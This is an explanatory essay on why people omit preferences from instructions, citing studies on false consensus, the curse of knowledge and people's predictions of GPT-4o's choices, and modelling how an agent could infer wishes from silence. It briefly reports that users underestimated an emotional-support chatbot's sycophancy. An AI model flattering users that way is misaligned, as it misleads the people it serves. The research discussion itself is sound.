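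Unlike liars and tasters, who are trying to hide something, people giving instructions want to be understood. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly tested people who were trying to be clear. Each of 40 speakers read a listener 16 sentences that the speaker knew were ambiguous, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and tried to convey one meaning of each. According to the Chicago Maroon, speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning only 61% of the time.

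Speakers more often overestimated than underestimated how well they were understood. When a listener misunderstood, the speaker felt understood anyway in 46% of cases, but when a listener understood, the speaker suspected a failure in only 12%. On these numbers, about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought they had got across had failed. The Chicago Maroon and the university's own article by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both give that share as 46%, but the figures don't add up on that reading.

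Another 37 people, who knew what each speaker meant, heard recordings and estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. So knowing the intended meaning was not enough to make people overconfident. Keysar suggested that speaking takes effort and that speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make themselves clear. If the same is true of written requests, the man's sister, who knows about the toaster, could judge how clear his message is better than he can.

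Listeners in this experiment were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later study with Chinese speakers in which the gaps were larger. Speakers thought listeners had understood 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time, but they had actually understood only about 44%. When both sides are this confident, neither has much reason to check that the listener understood.

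Written messages also lose the speaker's tone of voice. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley, Parker and Ng had students email or speak statements to one another, some sincere and some sarcastic. Senders expected recipients to tell which were sarcastic about 78% of the time either way. Recipients were right about 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by email, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

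These experiments measured whether people got across something they were trying to express (or, for the liars and tasters, to hide), but the man in the kitchen never expressed his toaster rule. *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (Van Boven, Medvec and Gilovich, 2003) comes closer to his situation because it studied preferences. Experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could discern them. Negotiators who were trying to hide their preferences also overestimated how much they had revealed.

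People are especially prone to overestimate how well their friends understand them. In *Closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people who used ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. They argue that people keep track of a stranger's different perspective because they know they must, but relax with a friend. They quote a woman who can't always remember the English names of spices when her husband helps her cook, yet expects him to know which ones she means. In *Do You Know Me?*, Johar and Gershoff ran three studies of people who rely on friends to choose for them. These people overestimated how well their friends knew their tastes, for example in films, and did so more with close friends.

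This gives the man another reason to expect a bare worktop. He may know that most people leave the toaster out, but still think that his friend, who has been in his kitchen many times, must have noticed that *he* doesn't. He would then skip the second step.

### Forgetting that others don't know, and assuming that others agree

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in imagining the position of someone who doesn't know what they know. It resembles false consensus, but it concerns facts. Suppose the man knows that the handle of his best pan comes off in hot water. Forgetting that his friend doesn't know this is an example of the curse of knowledge, while thinking that his friend also likes a bare worktop is an example of false consensus.

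Telling the friend also works better for the pan than for the toaster. Once the man mentions the handle, his friend knows what he knows and will probably take care of the pan for the same reasons. His friend may still think the toaster rule is silly after hearing it, and will forget it sooner.

False consensus and the curse of knowledge are easy to confuse because a person's preference is also a fact about that person. The man knows that he wants the toaster put away, but his friend may not know it. The man can therefore have the curse of knowledge without false consensus, if he overestimates how many people know his preference but not how many share it. To tell which mistake he made, one has to ask him both how many people want the toaster put away and how many would know that he does.

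Tullis and Feder (2022), reviewing earlier work, write that people are more likely to think others know an answer when they know it themselves. They add that this "curse of knowledge" may explain why teachers consistently overestimate what students know. The effect also extends to judgements about meaning. The online essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment by Keysar and Bly with obsolete idioms such as "the goose hangs high". Some people learned that the phrase meant things were going well, and others learned that it meant the opposite. Both groups expected strangers to understand it the way they had learned it.

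The clearest figures come from Lau, Chiu and Hong's *I Know What You Know* (2001). They showed 98 students in Hong Kong pictures of 30 landmarks and asked them to name each one and estimate what percentage of their classmates would know it.

| Landmark | Could name it | Estimate by students who could | Estimate by students who couldn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ocean Terminal, Hong Kong | 78.7% | 81.6% | 36.7% |
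| Empire State Building, New York | 45.3% | 51.4% | 31.9% |
| Government Palace, Macau | 18.7% | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| Guia Lighthouse, Macau | 12.0% | 51.1% | 28.7% |

As with false consensus, some difference between the two groups' estimates is reasonable. But the students who could name the lighthouse thought, on average, that half their classmates shared this knowledge, when only one in eight did, an overestimate of about 39 points. (Part of the error may come from the question, since a student can "know" a lighthouse without being able to name it.) So people who know an obscure fact can easily think it is common knowledge.

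### Do people leave out what they think others know?

People are fairly good at judging which facts are better known. Fussell and Krauss (1992) asked Columbia students what share of their fellow students could name each of 15 public figures. The group's average estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true shares, and Lau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for landmarks. However, averaging removes individual errors, and an instruction-giver has only their own estimate. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, report an average correlation of 0.67 in Fussell and Krauss's experiments, which presumably describes individuals.

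A correlation also measures only whether people get the pattern right. Someone who guessed 30 points too high for every landmark would have a perfect correlation. The students in Hong Kong ranked the landmarks very well, but their estimates averaged 40% when the true average was 27%. Likewise, the man may realise that more people care about dirty plates than about toasters and still misjudge whether he has to mention the toaster.

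People's estimates of what others know affect what they say. In another of Fussell and Krauss's experiments, students described the public figures to a partner who had to pick out the right picture. They gave shorter descriptions of figures they could expect the partner to know, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.28). It was much stronger for everyday objects such as kitchen utensils and tools (r = −0.66).

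Lau and colleagues suspected that the result was weak partly because speakers could wait for their partner's reaction and add details if needed. So they had a new group of students describe the 30 landmarks for a fellow student who could not reply. The students gave shorter descriptions of the landmarks that the first group had thought well known, and were more likely to use their names.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the whole hypothesis. But the estimates and the descriptions came from different students, so the experiment can't show that someone who overestimates what others know also explains less. It also tested knowledge of facts rather than preferences. Lau and colleagues suggest that some speakers in the earlier study gave a bare name because they knew it themselves and so assumed their partner did. This is still a reasonable guess, and it is the toaster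 hypothesis with knowledge in place of preference.

An older street experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect. Kutlak and colleagues describe how Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a local department store. He asked a third of them in a local accent, a third in the same accent while adding that he was from out of town, and the rest in his native rural Missouri accent. The second and third groups gave longer and more detailed directions. Only the listener's apparent knowledge had changed, so pedestrians must have been leaving out details for people who sounded local.

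People can also give extra information when they aren't sure what the listener knows. Kutlak and colleagues asked 29 people to describe celebrities to a stranger, and many gave more details than necessary, such as three novels by Hemingway when any one would have identified him. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, pairs of people took turns telling each other how to move objects around a grid and worded their instructions more carefully when the layout made a misunderstanding possible.

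Psychologists still disagree about how self-centred speakers are. Wu and Keysar taught people invented names for unfamiliar shapes and found that they often used these names with listeners who could not know them. Heller and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that speakers mostly did this when they also gave enough other information, which they interpreted as teaching the listener the names. Overall, the evidence suggests that people consider what the listener knows but sometimes get it wrong, and there is no reason to expect them to be better at judging what the listener wants.

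### Other reasons for leaving something out

The simplest alternative explanation is that short instructions usually work. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, and that listeners rely on this to fill in the rest. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that people can't begin to coordinate without assuming a vast amount of shared information. Someone who says "tidy the kitchen" couldn't list everything they assume the listener knows, such as to close the fridge and not to paint the walls.

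Mistakes are also easy to fix when people are talking face to face. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that found someone in a conversation stops to clear something up about once every 1.4 minutes. People do this less when they know they are addressing an artificial agent, so brevity that works between friends may work less well with an agent.

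A little arithmetic shows when leaving something out makes sense. Let *q* be the chance that the helper will do the right thing anyway, *c* the cost of mentioning it, and *L* the loss if the helper gets it wrong. Mentioning it is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose it takes the man five seconds to type "and put the toaster away" and ten seconds to put it away himself. He should omit the instruction whenever he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that his friend will put the toaster away without it. He doesn't need to think that everyone shares his rule. If he makes the same choice about twenty such details, some of them will go wrong even if he judged all the chances correctly.

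The same formula shows how much false consensus could matter. In the earlier example, 10% of people hold a preference, but its holders think 23.5% do. Treat those percentages as the chance that a helper would act on the preference. Someone with the correct figure would mention it if the effort of doing so was less than 90% of the loss from getting it wrong, while the threshold for someone with the inflated figure would be 76.5%. Their decisions differ only when the effort falls between those two thresholds, which can't happen often. If mentioning the preference takes five seconds and getting it wrong ruins an evening, both would mention it. False consensus matters much more for the few people whose estimates are close to 100%.

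The person may also have no settled preference to leave out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ratings people give to train language models often don't reflect genuine preferences. They found systematic inconsistencies in two sets of these ratings, and they also draw on decades of survey research. Converse (1964) found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Other research suggests that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The man may have had no view about where the fruit bowl should go until he saw it on the windowsill and disliked it there. He may then sincerely believe that he always wanted it on the table.

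Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for real preferences by checking whether people give the same answer when asked at different times and in different wordings, and whether the answer predicts what they do. For an instruction, this means asking people before the work is done, because a complaint afterwards can't show whether the person had the preference when they gave the instruction.

People may also have a firm preference but not foresee that it will matter. Most people would object if a helper threw away their sourdough starter, but few would think to forbid it, because they don't imagine anyone mistaking it for spoiled food. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found something similar when people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. Their predictions of how it would behave were better than chance, but they tended to overestimate its good traits and underestimate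 its bad ones. They underestimated its sycophancy by about 0.4 standard deviations, and someone who doesn't expect flattery has no reason to ask the chatbot to avoid it.

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, also found that people can't easily foresee the results of their instructions. Participants drew traffic rules for a robot carrying materials around a factory, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. They then chose between routes that followed all their rules and faster routes that broke some. Nearly everyone accepted some of the faster routes, and within 20 choices the robot's performance improved by 14% on average. Unlike the man in the kitchen, who asked for too little, these participants had asked for too much, but they too could have given better instructions if they had seen the result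 first.

Finally, people may keep quiet because they think a preference is odd, or too much to ask. Abbaschian describes Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, in which a request weighs more heavily the greater the social distance between two people, the more power the listener has over the speaker, and the bigger the imposition. A friend who tidies the kitchen is already doing a favour, and a rule about the toaster makes it bigger. A man who pays a cleaner might mention the toaster without hesitating.

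Embarrassment doesn't rule out the illusion of transparency. The negotiators who hid their preferences still overestimated how much their partners had picked up. So the man could be too embarrassed to mention his rule and still be hurt that his friend hadn't noticed it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different answers to a few questions one could ask the person who gave the instruction. The predictions in this table follow from the explanations, and nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

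| Why the person didn't mention it | Names it when asked to list everything they want, however obvious | Thinks it is common | Surprised when the helper doesn't do it | What should make them mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks nearly everyone wants it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learning that few people want it |
| Thinks this helper knows they want it | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Having a stranger as the helper |
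| Wants to save words | Yes | Not necessarily | Not very | A mistake that would be costly to fix |
| Has no settled preference | No | No firm opinion | No, but may dislike the result | Seeing some possible results |
| Didn't foresee that it would matter | No, but agrees at once if someone raises it | Often, if asked | Yes | Imagining what could go wrong |
| Thinks it is odd or too much to ask | Perhaps only in private | No | No, unless they think it shows | Learning that many people want it |

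The words "however obvious" matter because a man who thinks that everybody puts the toaster away may answer "no" to "anything else?" for the same reason that he left this preference out of his instructions. But a very specific question, such as "should the toaster go in the cupboard?", can create a preference in someone who had none.

Surprise is weaker evidence than it seems, since at least three of the explanations predict it, but what the person is surprised at can help tell them apart. "Who leaves a toaster out?" suggests false consensus, "you know I hate that" suggests he expected his friend to know him better, and "it never occurred to me that you'd throw it away" suggests he hadn't foreseen the problem.

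Suppose the man's whole message was "Could you tidy the kitchen before six? My parents are coming." He comes home to find six things wrong:

- The toaster is still out. He had told his sister that "normal people" put it away, so false consensus is a good candidate.
- The pan has lost its handle. He knew about the hot water and forgot that his friend didn't, which is the curse of knowledge.
- His friend has rearranged the cupboards. He had wanted them left alone but thought it would sound fussy to say so.
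- The sourdough starter is in the bin. He would have objected immediately if his friend had asked, but it hadn't crossed his mind.
- The fruit bowl is on the windowsill. He dislikes it there, though he couldn't have said beforehand where it belonged.
- The tea towel is on the floor. He had expected his friend to hang it up, but it takes two seconds to fix and wasn't worth a sentence.

Telling the man that few people put their toasters away might have made him mention the toaster, but it would not have saved the pan or the starter. It could even have made him say less about the cupboards, if he concluded that his household rules were stranger than he had thought. A person can leave things out of a single instruction for several reasons, so a high rate of omissions is poor evidence for any one reason.

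Asking people how common they think their unmentioned preferences are would not show why they left those preferences out either. Someone who had never thought about the toaster could still answer "80%", because they would consult their own view when asked. Their high estimate would then accompany the omission without having caused it.

An experiment could avoid this problem by changing what people believe. Participants would mark which of ten household requirements they hold and estimate how many people hold each one. A random half would then see the true percentages, and everyone would write an instruction for a helper. Since everyone has just read the same list, forgetfulness can't explain a difference between the two groups. If people leave out preferences because they overestimate how many others share them, those who learn that a preference is rarer than they thought should mention it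 more often than similar people who saw no percentages. If people leave out preferences because they are embarrassed, those who learn that a preference is more common than they thought should mention it more often.

Another group would write the instruction before seeing any list. If they left out far more requirements than the people who had read the list but not the percentages, most omissions would be requirements people hadn't thought of, and false consensus could explain only some of the rest.

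## How far people expect an AI to choose as they would

Self-projection means predicting that another person or an AI system will choose as one would oneself. For example, a man who tells a household robot to "tidy the kitchen" might not mention the toaster because he expects the robot to do what he would do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measured self-projection by asking people to predict the choices of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

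### Nine choices and ten predictions

In January 2025, 300 Americans on the research platform Prolific made nine choices for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two choices were bets, one was whether to wait longer for a larger payment, four involved sharing with a stranger, and two were games of strategy. Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions, plus a new one, on behalf of a busy user. They read the exact instruction given to the chatbot, which contained nothing about the user's tastes, and predicted the chatbot's average answer to each question. A prediction within 10% of that answer earned 100 tokens.

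The table shows six of the nine problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the guessing game, the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

| Problem | Average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average answer | Relative accuracy | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
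| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
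| Number from 0 to 100 in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Relative accuracy measures whether the average prediction is closer to what the AI chose or to what people chose. If *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the AI's average answer and *X* the participants' average choice, then

relative accuracy = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

The score is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's answer, 0 if it matches the human average, and 0.5 if it is halfway between them. In the plain sharing problem, the prediction was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's answer and 4.4 from the human average, which gives 0.20, the highest of the nine scores. The lowest was 0.08. He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people overestimate how closely an AI's choices resemble those of people in general.

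The formula doesn't account for direction, so it overstates how well participants did on the first bet. GPT-4o bet much less than people did, but participants predicted that it would bet slightly more. They would have come closer by predicting the human average.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the group result. In four of the nine problems, including the guessing game and the one about waiting, the average prediction was within three percentage points of the middle of the scale. People with no idea what an AI would do might have answered that way. This can't explain the sharing problems, where predictions were around 30% of the scale, but the result there depends on the AI. Participants didn't know that the chatbot was GPT-4o, and when He and colleagues gave the plain sharing problem to three other models, the average answers were 0, 31 and 89 tokens. The prediction of 31.7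 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini, which gave the middle answer.

### Predictions that follow one's own choice

The second measure is the slope of a line that He and colleagues fitted for each problem, relating participants' predictions to their own choices. It doesn't depend on what the AI actually chose. The slope in the plain sharing problem was 0.35, so participants who gave away 40 more tokens tended to predict that the AI would give away about 14 more. All nine slopes were positive, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The team had predicted positive slopes before collecting the data, in its pre-registration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

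The prisoner's dilemma has only two options, so its slope can be read as an ordinary false consensus effect with an AI as the target. Cooperators predicted a cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than defectors did, close to the average gap in the Stanford stories.

Careless answers probably make the slopes too low. When He and colleagues used people's choices in similar problems to correct for this in the betting and sharing problems, the slopes rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

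Participants might have remembered the number they had entered a few minutes earlier and repeated it as their prediction. The additional question tests this by having them predict how many of 200 tokens the AI would give away, a choice they had not faced themselves. Those who had been more generous in the other sharing problems predicted more generosity from the AI. Their choices in any one of those problems accounted for 11% to 18% of the variation in predictions, while their bets accounted for at most 4%.

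So participants weren't just repeating a number, though someone who remembered giving away 30 out of 100 could still have doubled it. People who staked more on the first bet also predicted slightly more giving. Betting has little to do with generosity, so part of the slopes may reflect a habit of entering high or low numbers.

People project onto an AI about as much as they project onto each other. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of an AI's. The slope for the AI was on average 0.87 times the slope for people, ranging from 0.63 to 1.24 times across the nine problems. But the average predictions about people were much more accurate. In the plain sharing problem, participants predicted an average of 23.9 tokens, and the true average was 20.1. The two groups took part months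 apart and differed in age, so small differences between them mean little.

Experience with AI made no clear difference. People who used AI tools on more days of the week had slopes about 0.06 lower, which could easily be chance, and people who had used a text chatbot had slopes 0.08 higher than those who hadn't. Neither frequent users nor paying subscribers predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. This isn't very surprising, since few people have asked a chatbot how many tokens to give a stranger. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether experience with an AI's choices on a particular task would help.

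### Whether the slope is a mistake

He and colleagues treat a slope of zero as correct, because the AI's average answer is the same whoever is predicting it. But participants didn't know that answer. If they thought a system trained on human writing would choose roughly as people do, their own choice was evidence about the AI, just as it is about other people. *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (Vanberg, 2019) makes a similar argument about economic experiments, where people's beliefs about others often correlate with their own choices.

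How steep a slope this can justify depends on how little people know. Suppose someone expects the AI to match the human average exactly. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of individual choices and *τ* the standard deviation of that person's uncertainty about the average. With bell-shaped distributions, the reasonable slope is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

In the plain sharing problem, *σ* was about 26 tokens, so a slope of 0.35 is reasonable for someone whose uncertainty about the average is about 19 tokens. When the stranger received double, the slope was 0.49, which is reasonable only if that uncertainty is about 27 tokens. This is close to the uncertainty of 29 tokens that someone would have if they thought every average from 0 to 100 was equally likely, and most adults surely know more than that about how generous people are. If they also doubt that the AI chooses as people do, the reasonable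 slope is even lower.

The sharing slopes are therefore probably too steep. The 15-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma is easier to defend, because people who know only their own answer can reasonably differ by 33 points. A better test would show participants some of the AI's answers to similar problems before they predicted the rest. If their predictions were reasonable inferences, the slope should then flatten quickly.

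Some of the slope may also come from people projecting their reasoning instead of their tastes, which hardly matter in the guessing game. A participant who enters 50 because it seems the best number may expect the AI to reach the same conclusion, and so predict 50 for it too.

Some evidence suggests that people expect AI to reason better than humans. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played guessing games against language models, and those who chose zero (the answer perfectly logical players would reach) did so because they expected the models to do the same. Six of them mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four expected cooperation. Participants in the research by He and colleagues showed little sign of this expectation as a group, since their average prediction for the AI was 48.6 and the average prediction for people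 in the later experiment was 48.5.

He and colleagues' participants also did not seem to expect the AI to follow the social norm. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in the UK and the US how appropriate different ways of dividing money were. People rated the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model acting for a person made the offer, though they rated the model's offers less appropriate overall. In earlier studies of this kind of game, people usually considered an equal split most appropriate. GPT-4o gave away nearly half, but He and colleagues' participants predicted it would give about a third, which is closer to what people do than to what they say one should do.

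### What self-projection could do to delegation

He and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to work out when self-projection would make people hand over decisions to an AI that they should keep. Suppose a charity asks someone for money. The ideal donation depends on how effective the charity is and how generous the donor is. The donor knows their own generosity but would have to research the charity. The AI knows about the charity but gives what a person of average generosity would want to give.

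Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of the ideal donation from one charity to another, *d* the donor's personal deviation from average generosity, and *ρ* their degree of self-projection. The loss is the square of the distance from the ideal donation, plus any cost of research. The donor has three options:

- give their usual amount without doing any research, for an expected loss of *s*²
- research the charity at a cost of *c* and then give the ideal amount, for a loss of *c*
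- delegate to the AI, for a true loss of *d*² but an expected loss of only (1 − *ρ*)²*d*²

Suppose *s* is 1, *d* is 1.2 and *ρ* is 0.4, a typical slope in the experiment. The donor's actual loss from delegating is 1.2² = 1.44, which is more than the loss of 1 from giving the usual amount. But the donor thinks the AI will go 40% of the way towards their own level of generosity, so they expect to lose only 0.6² × 1.44 = 0.52. They therefore delegate whenever research would mean a loss of more than 0.52. If research would mean a loss of 0.8, they lose 1.44 by delegating when they could have lost 0.8 by doing the research.

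The table gives the results for donors with other deviations, again with *s* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.4.

| Personal deviation | Loss they expect from delegating | True loss from delegating | They delegate if research costs more than | They should delegate if research costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.52 | never |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 0.92 | never |
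| 1.7 | 1.04 | 2.89 | never | never |

The donor with a deviation of 1.7 is unusual enough to realise that the AI won't suit them, so they never lose more than 1. The donor at 1.6 is slightly more typical, but sometimes doesn't realise this and loses 2.56. So people with moderately unusual preferences are the most likely to wrongly expect the AI to suit them.

Improving an AI can also hurt people who underestimate its faults. Suppose the AI always gives too much, and a donor of average generosity notices only half of the excess. If the excess is 2.1, the donor expects a loss of 1.05² = 1.10 and doesn't delegate. If developers reduce the excess to 1.9, the donor expects a loss of 0.95² = 0.90, delegates when research costs more than 0.90, and actually loses 1.9² = 3.61 each time.

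These results assume that the donor is wrong about the AI but certain of their prediction. A donor who reasonably inferred the AI's choice from their own would know that the guess might be wrong, and would count that risk as a further loss. In the first example, if individual tastes also have a standard deviation of 1, this risk raises the expected loss from 0.52 to 0.92, and the donor would delegate much less often. Whether self-projection leads to too much delegation therefore depends partly on how confident people are in their predictions, which He and colleagues did not measure.

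Nobody in their experiment delegated anything. In a separate study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were more likely to delegate decisions to it. But those beliefs were about the AI's accuracy, not about whether it shared the participant's tastes.

### From predictions to instructions

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment also wrote no instructions. Someone who wants to give away 30 tokens and expects the AI to give 32 has little reason to mention an amount, and would be surprised when it gave 49. People could plausibly leave a preference unstated for this reason, but the experiment shows only that their expectation was mistaken. GPT-4o is also an old model, and He and colleagues made it answer without writing out any reasoning. The relative accuracy figures could be very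 different for a current model, but the slopes should depend less on the model because they measure how people's predictions differ from one another.

No direct replication with a newer model seems to have appeared. In the closest later study, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people did write instructions. The 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then described their preferences for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which would make similar choices for them. The model's choices matched the participants' own 71% of the time with these instructions, 74% with the participant's 13 earlier choices instead, and 65% with no information about the participant.

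Participants could have written better instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their earlier choices, the match rate was 73%. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. People may have written so little because they expected the AI to choose sensibly, which to them meant choosing as they would. But Ellis and Huang did not ask participants what they expected the AI to choose without instructions. They attribute the gap to difficulty in putting preferences into words, and their data support this explanation. Earlier choices had no clear advantage over instructions for people whose own choices were consistent with standard economic theory, and the advantage grew as people's choices departed from it. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, also found that people vary a lot in how well they instruct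 AI agents acting on their behalf.

Participants were also poor judges of whether their instructions had worked. They could let the AI act on either their instructions or their earlier choices, and 82% picked the option they expected to do at least as well as the other. Of those for whom one option was actually better, only 56% picked it, which is not clearly better than chance.

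## How an agent should interpret silence, and when it should ask

Suppose a household robot gets the message "tidy the kitchen" from someone it has never worked for. The message leaves open whether the toaster belongs on the worktop or in the cupboard. What the robot can infer from this silence depends on how common each preference is and how often the people who hold it would have mentioned it.

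### What an agent can infer from silence

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person holds a preference, given that they said nothing about it, is proportional to

share of people who hold it × share of its holders who stay silent

In an invented group of 100 people giving an agent instructions, 80 want the toaster left out and 20 want it in the cupboard. Of the 80, 90% don't mention their preference, which makes 72 silent people. If the other 20 know their preference is unusual, only 20% of them might stay silent, which adds 4 more. The chance that a silent person wants the toaster in the cupboard is then 5% (4 of 76). But if false consensus keeps 70% of the 20 silent, because they think everybody puts the toaster away, the chance is 16% (14 of 86).

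Before reading the message, the robot should have put the chance of B at 20%. Silence is strong evidence against B if most B-holders speak up, and weak evidence if most don't. It is no evidence if A-holders and B-holders are silent equally often. If B-holders are embarrassed about their rule, they might be silent more often than A-holders, and then silence would make B *more* likely. "If he'd wanted that, he would have said so" is therefore a good argument only about preferences that people usually mention.

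False consensus is only one possible reason for a high silence rate. In *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, Zhao (2026) works out when language learners should conclude that a phrase they never hear is wrong. In this theory, the chance of hearing a phrase is the chance that someone has reason to express its meaning, times the chance that they choose that phrase to express it. For the toaster, a 70% silence rate could mean that every B-holder thinks of it and 30% mention it, or that only 30% think of it and all of those mention it. Zhao proves that counts of what people say can't separate the two factors. The robot can calculate the 16% without separating them, but a reminder about appliances would probably help people who forgot the toaster more than people who think the answer is obvious.

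Zhao's theory also shows why repeated silence can add little. If every person decided afresh each time whether to mention the toaster, the chance of B would fall from 16% after the first silent request to 2% after the tenth. But if 70% of B-holders never mention it and the rest always do, and A-holders are just as consistent, the chance is still 16% after the tenth. The second pattern seems more realistic, because a belief that everyone puts the toaster away would probably last from one request to the next.

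Silence about the toaster means more in a message that explains how to fold the tea towels than in a bare "tidy the kitchen", because someone who gives that much detail would probably have mentioned a toaster rule too. But such a person is also more likely to have a toaster rule. In Zhao's example, a similar conflict reverses the ranking of two phrases. A learner is initially 90% sure that the first phrase is allowed and 60% sure that the second is. If they are allowed, the learner expects to hear the first on 30% of occasions and the second on 4%. After six occasions without hearing either, the learner thinks the first is less likely to be allowed than the second.

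People adjust such inferences to the speaker. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), listeners who hear "pick up the tall cup" normally infer that there is also a short cup. They didn't infer this when the experimenters had told them that the speaker had a language impairment and the speaker kept giving redundant descriptions. An agent could likewise learn how much each person leaves out. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives a formula for a related problem, in which a listener infers the facts and the speaker's bias at the same time.

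Silence rates for human helpers may not apply to AI agents. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that users often expect a fluent AI system to work out missing goals, which would make them leave out more. Nobody seems to have measured how often people leave out household preferences when instructing either one. An agent with many users could do without silence rates by asking a random sample of those who said nothing about the toaster. If 16 out of 100 want it put away, the chance of B given silence is about 16%.

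### Whether people choose what to leave out

Rational speech act models are the main formal account of how listeners fill gaps in what people say. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (2015) describes them as a Bayesian version of Grice's theory. In these models, the speaker imagines how a listener would interpret each possible message, and tends to choose one that conveys the meaning well with little effort. The listener works backwards from the message to the meaning. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that listeners must therefore use their own prior beliefs to fill in what the speaker leaves unsaid. If the speaker misjudges those beliefs, the listener will fill in the wrong thing.

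A small version of the model shows how false consensus could raise the silence rate. Let *x* be the chance, in the speaker's mind, that the helper will do the right thing unprompted. Let *c* be the effort of mentioning it, and *α* how consistently the speaker picks the better message. Then

odds of staying silent = (*x* × e^*c*)^*α*

With *c* = 1.07 and *α* = 2.58, speakers with accurate beliefs behave as in the first toaster example. A-holders expect an 80% chance of success and stay silent 90% of the time, while B-holders expect a 20% chance and stay silent 20% of the time. Assuming the average estimate across all 100 people is correct, the table shows what happens when B-holders overestimate how common their preference is, and therefore how likely the helper is to act on it.

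| False consensus effect | B-holders' estimate of B | B-holders who stay silent | Chance of B given silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 15 points | 32% | 46% | 11% |
| 30 points | 44% | 66% | 15% |
| 34 points | 47% | 70% | 16% |

So an effect of ordinary size could double the chance that a silent person wants B. But the two constants were chosen to fit invented silence rates, and if people simply compared effort with expected loss, the same misjudgement would change few people's decisions. Real speakers are also less rational than the model assumes. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* cites research showing that they are often wordy, uninformative or ambiguous by accident.

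Sometimes people leave out a requirement because the situation never crossed their mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. Her formula rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she doesn't include lava, and a robot that maximises her formula may drive into it.

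Their alternative is to treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she probably wrote a formula that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written formula | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* × how well the resulting behaviour in those places serves the true goal)

Here *β* measures how good Alice is at writing formulas. Because there was no lava in those places, "avoid lava" and "ignore lava" would have led to the same behaviour, so Alice's formula is equally likely under either goal. In terms of the toaster rule, both groups are silent 100% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from the silence. It then plans for the worst goal that fits the evidence, so it drives around the lava.

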